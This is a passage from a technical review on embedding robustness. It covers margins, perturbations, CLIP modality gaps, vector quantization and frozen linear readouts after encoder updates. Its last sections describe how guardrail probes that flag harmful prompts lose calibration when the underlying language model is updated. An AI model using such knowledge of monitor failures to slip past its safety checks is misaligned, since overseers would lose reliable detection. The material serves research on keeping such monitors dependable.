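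A follow-up on medical images leaves this question open. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise five subtypes of lung cancer in microscope slides, giving more weight to slides with small logit margins. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training slides and 0.64 on validation slides, but these compare the logit margin with the distance in embedding space, not with the input margin. With a linear head, the two differ only because the class vectors are unevenly spaced, so even a perfect correlation would not show how much a slide can change before the prediction changes.

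### How far ordinary edits move an embedding

Some researchers measure how far a perturbation moves the embedding, rather than how far the embedding is from the boundary. Liu and colleagues propose DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and all its edited versions. For embeddings of length 1, it ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0 when no edit moves the embedding. Adding edits can never lower it.

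They prefer DivergenceRadius to half the largest distance between two versions, which can understate the scatter. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 point in directions that cancel out completely. Their DivergenceRadius is 1, but half the largest distance between them is 0.87.

Liu and colleagues measured four CLIP encoders and two encoders from DINOv2, the predecessor of Meta's DINOv3, under the nine common edits, each at five evenly spaced strengths. Embeddings from vision transformers moved less than those from convolutional networks of similar size with the same kind of training. Embeddings from larger encoders generally moved more than those from smaller ones in the CLIP family but less in the DINOv2 family. The ranking of encoders also depended on the edit. For two encoders of the same size and design, the average radius under JPEG compression was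 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

Average accuracy on the edited images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, both for a zero-shot classifier built on CLIP and for a linear head on DINOv2. A line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with a small error.

A wide spread of margins could explain this linear relationship, even though DivergenceRadius does not use the decision boundary. Suppose the margins of a set of images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. An edit that moves every embedding 0.1 straight towards its boundary flips the predicted labels of 20% of the images, and a movement of 0.2 flips 40%, so accuracy falls linearly with distance moved. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same movements would flip only 10% and 20%. If this explanation is right, the slope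 depends on the classifier, and a line fitted to one classifier could be wrong for another.

Even for a single classifier, the edit that moves embeddings the farthest may not lower accuracy the most. On ImageNet, defocus blur produced CLIP's largest average radius and lowered zero-shot accuracy by 8.3 points, but glass blur lowered it by 9.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to keep the embeddings of compressed images close to those of the originals. This reduced the movement and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, but only because a second training term kept the clean embeddings near their old positions. Without that term, accuracy fell. An encoder can always reduce movement by drawing all its embeddings together, but this also shrinks the margins. If it gives every image the same embedding, compression causes no movement, but the encoder cannot classify anything.

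### Small edits to search queries

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) tested how editing a search query changes the images it finds, using 190 queries, about a million video frames and seven CLIP-style models. Some edits were trivial, such as typos and changes of case or punctuation. Others reduced the query to keywords, replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole sentence.

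Tran and Rossetto recorded how much each edit changed the ranking of the frames, giving more weight to the top of the list, and how far it moved the query's embedding. Reducing and paraphrasing queries changed the rankings most and moved the embeddings farthest. But trivial edits changed the rankings most relative to how far they moved the embeddings, which Tran and Rossetto call brittleness. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query could change the results.

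The geometry of ranking makes such changes likely. Two frames swap places when the query's embedding crosses the flat surface where both score equally, just as a linear head's predicted class changes when an embedding crosses its decision boundary. A million frames form about 500 billion pairs, each with its own surface, so any query lies very close to many of these surfaces. A classifier with ten labels has only 45 pairs, so these results do not imply that a full stop would often change the predicted class.

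Tran and Rossetto's brittleness measure also inflates the scores of small edits. They divide the change in ranking by the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), which for embeddings of length 1 is half the squared straight-line distance. A movement of 0.4 is four times as long as one of 0.1, but its cosine distance is 16 times as large (0.08 compared with 0.005). If rankings changed in exact proportion to the straight-line distance, the smaller edit would therefore score as four times as brittle, before they take the logarithm. Their finding that trivial edits affect results is sound, but their comparison of those edits with paraphrases is less certain.

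Differences between the models are more informative. A multilingual model had some of the most stable rankings overall but was brittle, meaning that its rankings changed unusually often for the distance its embeddings moved. Two other models, one fine-tuned on character-level changes and one with a large language model as its text encoder, had stable rankings and low brittleness.

### Chest X-rays

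Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, measured movement and performance for four frozen encoders on chest X-rays. They trained a small network on top of each encoder to detect 14 findings, then changed the test images with noise, brightness and contrast shifts, and two kinds of attack. They measured performance as the AUC averaged over the findings.

Embeddings moved the most for I-JEPA, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, under strong noise. The cosine similarity between its clean and noisy embeddings fell to 0.33, an angle of about 71 degrees, and its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.54.

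For changes in brightness and contrast, how far the embeddings moved often did not match how much the AUC fell. Similarity was often lowest at the first of the four levels, where it fell to 0.39 for one encoder and 0.41 for another, while the AUC kept falling up to the fourth level. Mansur and colleagues describe the first level as the mildest, but it multiplies brightness by 0.3 or contrast by 0.2, which is a drastic change. The levels run from dark to bright and from low to high contrast, so we can't conclude that mild changes move embeddings the most, although the mismatch between similarity and AUC remains.

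One possible reason is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If darkening moves every X-ray's embedding in the same direction, all the scores shift together and the AUC stays the same, even though many scores may cross a fixed decision threshold. The classifiers were also weak on clean images, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.65, so they had little performance to lose.

Training the small networks on perturbed images as well as clean ones raised embedding similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case, but the more stable embeddings did not always improve predictions much. Average AUC across the perturbations rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for I-JEPA but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for another encoder, RadJEPA.

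### Why both movement and margin matter

If an edit moves the embeddings of two photographs by 0.2 each, it cannot change the class of a photograph with a margin of 0.3, but it may change the class of one with a margin of 0.1. Measuring only the movement misses this difference, while measuring only the margin does not show how far the edit moves each embedding. Comparing movement with margin can rule out a change of class but cannot prove that one will happen.

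Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state that an edit that moves the list of class scores by a distance D can change the predicted class only if the clean logit margin is at most √2 D. The √2 arises for the same reason as in the certified radius of Tsuzuku and colleagues, but this rule needs no assumption about the network.

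One study tested frozen, ordinary encoders with linear heads, among other models, under six mild edits, including small rotations, noise and JPEG compression. An image's clean logit margin had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of edits that left its predicted class unchanged. So for ordinary encoders, the margin helps predict which images will keep their predicted class under mild edits.

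The size of a change in pixels was a poor predictor of how often it flipped a model's prediction. On CIFAR-10, brightening changed the images about twice as much as JPEG compression did, measured by the l2 norm at the network's input. But brightening flipped only 2.8% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 21.7% for compression.

Kalita and Singh use the √2 rule to build a guarantee from both quantities:

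1. Take 1,000 images from the setting where the model will work. They need no labels.
2. Apply the six edits to each image and record √2 times the largest movement of its scores.
3. Sort these values and, for an error rate of 5%, take the 951st smallest as the threshold.
4. Certify a new image if its clean logit margin is above the threshold.

A new image has at most a 5% chance of receiving a certificate and still changing class under one of the six edits. This limit held in all 84 runs. Certifying a new image takes only one forward pass, because the calibration images already provide a typical upper limit on movement. The guarantee covers only these edits, applies on average over images, and can fail if the new images differ from the calibration set.

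For text, the adjusted margin of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combines the two quantities for each input instead.

Neither quantity shows whether a prediction is right. On a set of retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's classifiers kept its predictions under more than 90% of the edits, although only 62% of those predictions were correct. Among clean images with similar margins, the amount of movement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC of only 0.515, barely better than chance. A score based on stability under the edits detected errors less well than the model's ordinary confidence did. For the frozen convolutional networks, the AUC was 0.819 for the stability score and 0.876 for confidence.

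Measuring movement is more useful when an attack has distorted the clean scores. Kalita and Singh ran PGD attacks on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, changing each colour value by up to two steps out of 255. Stability under the six edits separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. The AUC for confidence was below 0.5 because the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones, as one would expect if the attack had pushed them well past the boundary. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it by also making the new prediction stable, but this attack succeeded much less often.

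### Moving the classes apart

A more direct test is to change the margins and see whether errors change. This is easy with zero-shot classifiers, because moving the label texts' embeddings moves the decision boundaries.

Ma, Cheng and colleagues, in *TIMA* (2026), examined which images had the smallest margins under attack. They used a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images and changed each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255. The logit margin correlated at −0.685 with the similarity between the text of the true label and the text of the strongest competing label. They conclude that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lose more of their margin and need more protection.

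The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it uses the margin under attack rather than how much the attack changed the margin. The paper also defines the margin as the rival's score minus the true class's score, so a larger value is worse, and a negative correlation would mean that similar classes do better. With embeddings of length 1, the gap between two labels' scores cannot exceed the distance between their text embeddings, which is 1 for a cosine of 0.5 but only 0.447 for a cosine of 0.9. Similar labels therefore have small gaps whichever label scores higher, and this alone could produce a correlation of either sign. Dividing each gap by this distance would give a fairer comparison.

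One remedy is to spread the label texts apart, as an earlier method called LAAT does. But Ma and colleagues found that LAAT damages the relations between labels that CLIP has learned, such as the closeness of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks on CIFAR-10. Their method, TIMA, also spreads the texts, but penalises any change in the class probabilities that the texts give to clean images. For images that are easy to confuse, it also trains the image encoder to keep a larger gap between the correct label's score and the scores of similar labels.

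The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets. TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and leaves the texts unchanged. Every model except the original CLIP was trained on attacks of size 1/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 1/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.8% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| TeCoA | 53.8% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| LAAT | 47.8% | 26.1% | 11.7% |
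| TIMA | 59.3% | 32.7% | 21.7% |

LAAT did better than TeCoA against the large attack but worse on clean images and against the small attack. The methods differ in other ways too, so spreading the texts may not explain the whole difference. Adding only TIMA's text component to TeCoA gives a cleaner comparison. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the large attack from 1.9% to 5.6% and clean accuracy from 43.9% to 44.5%. Larger distances between labels can therefore help if the labels keep their meaning.

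Ma and colleagues also trained models with both methods on clean images only. TIMA then averaged 11.7% accuracy under the small attack, compared with 0.9% for TeCoA, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. This is good evidence that changing the margins alone can provide some robustness, although far less than training on attacked images. All these figures come from PGD attacks, which can miss perturbations that change the predicted class.

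Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, use the similarity between classes instead of trying to reduce it. They point out that earlier methods defend only narrow classes such as "wolf". Attacks on broader classes such as "canine" still succeed against models trained with those methods, and the same images often fool the narrow classifier too.

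Dong and colleagues arrange the labels in a tree, for example from "animal" through "mammal" and "canine" to "wolf", and train CLIP against attacks on all levels at once. They place the embeddings in a ball with hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Broad classes lie near the centre and narrow ones near the edge. They prove that the largest possible score margin also grows without limit from the centre to the edge, so each level of the tree has its own range of margins.

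An unlimited score margin does not mean unlimited robustness, because part of the extra margin comes from the stretching of space near the edge of the ball. A small movement of the original embedding there also produces a much larger change in hyperbolic distance.

The gains were small. Over 15 datasets, average accuracy under attacks of 1/255 was 44.3% with one tree and 45.4% with five, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was 62.1% and 62.5%, compared with 61.7%. The training also used broader attacks and adjusted part of the text encoder, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the different margin sizes.

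## What happens when the boundary moves

A decision can change even if the input does not. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* gives the example of an ImageNet photograph that CLIP labels correctly when it chooses between "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but incorrectly when the phrases are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". The new text embeddings move the boundary to the other side of the photograph's embedding. According to the paper, a new template can reduce the accuracy of such models by more than 6%.

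Compressing stored vectors also moves the boundary. Updating the encoder while keeping the old readout has a similar effect, but it moves all the embeddings and leaves the boundary in place.

### Noise in the references

Suppose a classifier gives an embedding y the class of the nearest reference, which may be a label text or a prototype. Let D₁ and D₂ be the squared distances from y to references x₁ and x₂, with D₁ the smaller. If noise ε₁ moves x₁, the first squared distance becomes

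‖y − x₁ − ε₁‖² = D₁ − 2(y − x₁)·ε₁ + ‖ε₁‖²

For small noise, the last term is much smaller than the middle one, so we can leave it out to a first approximation. If each coordinate of the noise is independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the middle term has a standard deviation of 2s√D₁. The same holds for x₂, and the variances add. The gap D₂ − D₁ therefore changes by a random amount with standard deviation 2s√(D₁ + D₂), and the class flips if this change wipes out the gap:

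chance of a flip ≈ Φ(−(D₂ − D₁) / (2s√(D₁ + D₂)))

If the distances are 1.20 and 1.25 and s = 0.02, the squared distances are 1.44 and 1.5625. The gap between them is 0.1225, with a standard deviation of 0.0693. The gap is therefore 1.77 standard deviations wide, and the chance of a flip is about 3.9%.

Suppose that part of both distances is a shared offset of length 0.9, at right angles to the difference between the two references. Removing it subtracts 0.81 from each squared distance and leaves the gap at 0.1225. But the standard deviation falls to 0.0470, and the chance of a flip to about 0.5%. The boundary pivots near the references, so the same small turn moves it farther at a distant point than at a near one.

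The neglected quadratic term, ‖ε₂‖² − ‖ε₁‖², has a standard deviation of 2s²√d in d dimensions. With 512 dimensions this is 0.018, and including the term raises the two chances to about 4.4% and 0.8%. The term matters more as the noise grows, because its standard deviation is proportional to s² rather than s.

Noise in the references can cause far more flips than the same noise in the picture. If the two references are 0.7 apart, the embedding margin is 0.1225/(2 × 0.7) = 0.0875, and the earlier formula for a moving embedding gives a flip chance of only 1 in 160,000. The chance is the same if both references move by the same random vector, since that is equivalent to moving the picture the opposite way. The flip chance therefore depends heavily on whether a new template shifts all the label texts together or each one differently.

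A moved boundary also affects every input at once. The 3.9% is an average over many draws of the noise, so a single draw may flip a large share of similar pictures or none of them.

### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's embeddings contain an offset much like the one in the example. Image embeddings occupy one region of the sphere and text embeddings another, and the vector between their averages is called the modality gap. The gap is surprising because training is supposed to bring the embeddings of each image and its caption together.

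Chowers and colleagues attribute the gap between pictures and texts to CLIP's loss, which depends on how much closer a picture is to its own caption than to the other captions. Once that difference is large enough, the loss is close to zero, even if all the pictures are far from all the texts.

Two theorems describe how training produces a constant offset between images and texts. The first assumes that images and texts start as two tight clusters, far apart compared with their width, and shows that the first training steps flatten each cluster along the line between them. The second assumes that the clusters are already flat in that direction and that the soft matching between images and texts is balanced, so that every text receives the same total weight from the images and every image receives the same total weight from the texts. The forces that pull pairs together and push others apart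 then cancel along the line between the clusters, and training ends with a constant offset at right angles to both.

The starting condition holds for randomly initialised CLIP models. In small simulations, the balance condition did not hold at the start but held approximately late in training. In some simulations, the gap closed completely. The theorems therefore explain how a gap can survive training but do not show that it must.

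Two more theorems concern robustness. First, if the gap is at right angles to the differences between the texts, moving the images towards the texts makes a flip less likely under uncorrelated noise with mean zero. The proof assumes that the noise does not move the midpoint between two texts, so the variance in the proof lacks a part that the formula above includes, but both variances grow with the distance from image to text. Second, shifting every text by the same vector, at right angles to their differences, never changes which text is nearest to an image, because all the squared distances from that image change by the same amount.

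The correction follows from these results and needs no retraining:

1. Subtract the average text embedding from the average image embedding to get the gap g.
2. Find the principal components of the text embeddings, the directions in which they vary, and remove the part of g that lies along them. With the components as the columns of V, this leaves g′ = g − VVᵀg.
3. Shift every text embedding by g′, towards the images.

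The system must then compare distances. If it compares dot products, the shift adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the noise.

Chowers and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings of several CLIP-style models and counted how often the nearest label stayed the same. That rate rose steadily as they closed the gap, while accuracy on clean embeddings did not change. Other kinds of uncorrelated noise gave similar results.

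In real models, the gap is not exactly at right angles to the texts. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the texts can vary in all 512 dimensions of a typical CLIP space, so nothing of g remains after step 2. A looser version of the correction ignores directions in which the texts hardly vary. It can change some clean decisions, but in tests on ImageNet and a captioning dataset it raised stability by up to about 10% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

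Closing the gap also helped when the researchers rounded the embeddings to a limited number of levels. Rounding errors did not always average to zero, so the best correction minimised the gap after rounding. These tests may exaggerate the problem, because the levels were spread evenly from −3 to 3. A typical coordinate of a 512-dimensional vector of length 1 is about 0.04, so even 256 levels would give steps of 0.023, more than half that size.

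The assumptions fail for rephrased text. Rephrasing causes movement that does not average to zero and lies almost entirely within the directions in which texts already vary. The researchers still tested the correction, using multiple-choice questions about pictures. They replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and the wrong ones with random answers from the dataset. Accuracy rose considerably when they closed the gap.

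That result is hard to explain with the theory. Shifting the texts by g′ changes the effect of noise only through the part of the noise that lies along g′, and rephrasing produces almost no noise in that direction. The random wrong answers are also new options rather than rewordings of the old ones. The correction may well be useful for rephrased text, but the reason is unclear.

### Compressing stored vectors

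A search system may hold billions of vectors, so engineers often store each coordinate with fewer bits. With one bit per coordinate, a 768-dimensional vector takes 96 bytes. Rounding the vectors may change the system's decisions.

A large enough margin guarantees that matches stay separated from non-matches after the vectors are compressed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) considers pairs of unit vectors whose dot products separate matches from non-matches with a margin m. If compression moves each vector by at most m/4, no dot product changes by more than m/2, so at least half of the margin remains. With m = 0.2, each vector may move by up to 0.05, and the proof shows that a code with about 5.4 bits per dimension is enough to stay within that limit.

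Eight bits can be enough in practice, even without a guarantee. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which describes a model that produces embeddings for mapping the Earth's surface, reports little difference in test results after storing the model's 32-bit values in 8 bits.

One- and two-bit codes are a harder case. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) studies the comparisons a search makes, such as whether item x₁ or x₂ is closer to the query. Compression can change a comparison only if the error it adds to the difference between the two distances is larger than the margin, which is the size of that difference before compression. For any cutoff, the chance of a flip is therefore at most the chance that the margin is below the cutoff plus the chance that the error is above it.

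The test used text embeddings from the company Cohere, stored in two bits per coordinate. When the margin was less than a quarter of the error's standard deviation, the comparison flipped 48.6% of the time. None of the 309 comparisons with margins above five standard deviations flipped.

Both distances in a comparison involve the same compressed query, so they share part of their error, and that part cancels. For the Cohere embeddings, the variance of the comparison error was 2.4 to 7.4 times smaller than it would be if the two errors were independent. For embeddings from MiniLM, a small text encoder, it was only 1.05 to 1.10 times smaller. The formula for independent errors can therefore greatly overestimate the variance for one encoder and be nearly right for another.

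This also explains why accurate distances do not guarantee accurate decisions. Rotating the Cohere vectors before compressing them raised the rank correlation between exact and approximate distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but the error rate in identifying the nearest item rose from 5.8% to 8.8%. Less of the error cancelled after the rotation, and Xiao and Cao also attribute the rise to changes in the bias and scale of the errors.

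Across 24 combinations of dataset and code, the margin-to-error ratio predicted ranking flips with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for distance accuracy. For the comparisons that decide which links to keep in a search graph, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.05, respectively. These results strongly support measuring margins against the error in the decision itself.

### A reported collapse of toxicity classifiers

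In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models, then froze the classifiers and perturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. They report that noise of size 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about 1 degree, reduced the AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so monitoring confidence might not reveal the failure.

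The perturbation turned each embedding by about 31 degrees, much more than 1 degree. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of the 896 coordinates, so its length was about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding.

The paper's calculation implies that noise flips a typical score only about 5% of the time, so it does not predict a collapse. The paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 and treats a value near 3 as the point where classification drops to chance, but this ratio is the squared score divided by the variance of the noise. Its square root is 1.67, so a typical score is 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary, and the probability of a flip is Φ(−1.67).

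This 5% is only a rough guide to the experiment, because the calculation ignores that the classifier divides each coordinate by its spread before using it. This step enlarges the noise in coordinates that vary little. Two other problems remain regardless of how much the noise grows.

Sahoo and colleagues report that the AUC falls suddenly, dropping by less than 5% for noise below 0.01 but reaching near-random performance above 0.02. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2). Suppose noise of 0.01 lowers it from 0.85 to 0.80. By this formula, the noise has raised the variance of the scores by about 52%. Doubling the noise quadruples its variance, which makes the increase about 207% and lowers the AUC to about 0.72, still well above the 0.50 of random guessing.

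The second problem is that other perturbations caused the same collapse. In one version, the researchers added the same vector to every embedding. This shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, apart from small differences caused by rescaling the embeddings to length 1, so the AUC should barely change. But it fell to about 50% at the largest size tested, much as it did with random noise.

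Distance to the boundary therefore does not explain the reported collapse, and Sahoo and colleagues identify nothing else that does. Their claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate is also uncertain, because the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one 0.6 billion. Above all, the perturbations were simulated, and the researchers warn that real updates may move embeddings differently.

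### What real updates do to a fixed readout

Several studies have since tested real updates using probes, which are linear heads on the internal activations of language models. Probes can detect things such as harmful requests with little compute.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, then kept the probes fixed while changing the models in twelve ways. Storing the models' weights with fewer bits had little effect, with median AUC losses of 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning did more harm, with median losses of 0.037 to 0.057, and left 13.75% of the probes with an AUC below 0.70. The damage depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests with probes for private information, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe from unsafe requests.

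Retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the cases Duan checked. The information was therefore usually still in the activations, but the old boundary was now in the wrong place.

Even large movements can do little harm to a probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to versions of those models fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The cosine between a prompt's old and new activations was between 0.79 and 0.96, or 16 to 38 degrees of rotation. The simulated noise of 31 degrees is within this range, but the AUC on the main set of test prompts changed by at most 0.011. On a second set from other sources, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.042.

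The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. If this turn were the only source of loss, the old probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% to 86%. On the main set, it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably parallel to the probe's boundary, and movement parallel to the boundary doesn't change the probe's score.

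A probe can fail seriously at a fixed threshold even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | AUC before and after | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
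|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.917, 0.911 | 17.4 times as many | 39.6% to 79.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 0.920, 0.921 | 6.8 times as many | 41.3% to 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916, 0.916 | 3.2 times as many | 42.0% to 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 times as many | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| Tulu 3, last training step | 0.987, 0.987 | 0.9 times as many | 82.8% to 81.4% |

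In the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two percentages because it averages many random splits. If harmless scores are normally distributed and keep the same spread, this rise corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations towards the threshold. The scores of harmful prompts also rose, so the order of the scores hardly changed. In the fourth row, scores fell and the probe missed most of the harmful prompts.

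Across all 18 tests, no AUC changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. Most of the failures came from updates to base models, but those tests also used a different prompt format from the rest, so the type of update may not be the reason.

A shift in the average score explains much of the change in error rate, but not all of it. Shire and Kim predicted the new error rate from the old scores in 63 further comparisons. Predictions that adjusted only the average score came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73% of them, and adjusting the spread as well raised this to 90.5%. A simple repair is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choose the threshold again. In nine tests, this brought the share of prompts flagged back to within about 2% of the target.

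### Replacing the encoder

If a separately trained encoder replaces the old one, the old boundary is useless without translation, because the coordinates of the two spaces have no common meaning. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that every model that uses the embeddings needs retraining, and that the changeover can take months. Its remedy is to learn a linear map from the new embeddings to the old ones. Another option is to train the new encoder to be compatible from the start, but *When the Bill Falls* (2026) points out that this requires control over the encoder's training.

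*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested learned maps that translate queries from a new encoder into the old encoder's space, using collections of a million stored items. The maps were trained on 20,000 items embedded by both encoders. For text, a rotation recovered 95% to 97% of the search results that re-embedding everything would give, and a small neural network recovered 98% to 99%. The network recovered only 71.5% when the old vectors came from a much simpler method based on word averages.

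Vejendla also reports 59% to 72% for text with no map, but these figures are hard to interpret because the two text encoders produce vectors of different lengths (384 and 768 numbers), which cannot be compared directly.

A map that restores the order of a probe's scores may not make its old threshold work again. Duan found that a linear map fitted without labels repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests, judged by AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Shire and Kim fitted such maps in 27 cases and kept the old thresholds. AUC stayed high in every case, but with an unrestricted linear map, the share of harmless prompts flagged was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13.
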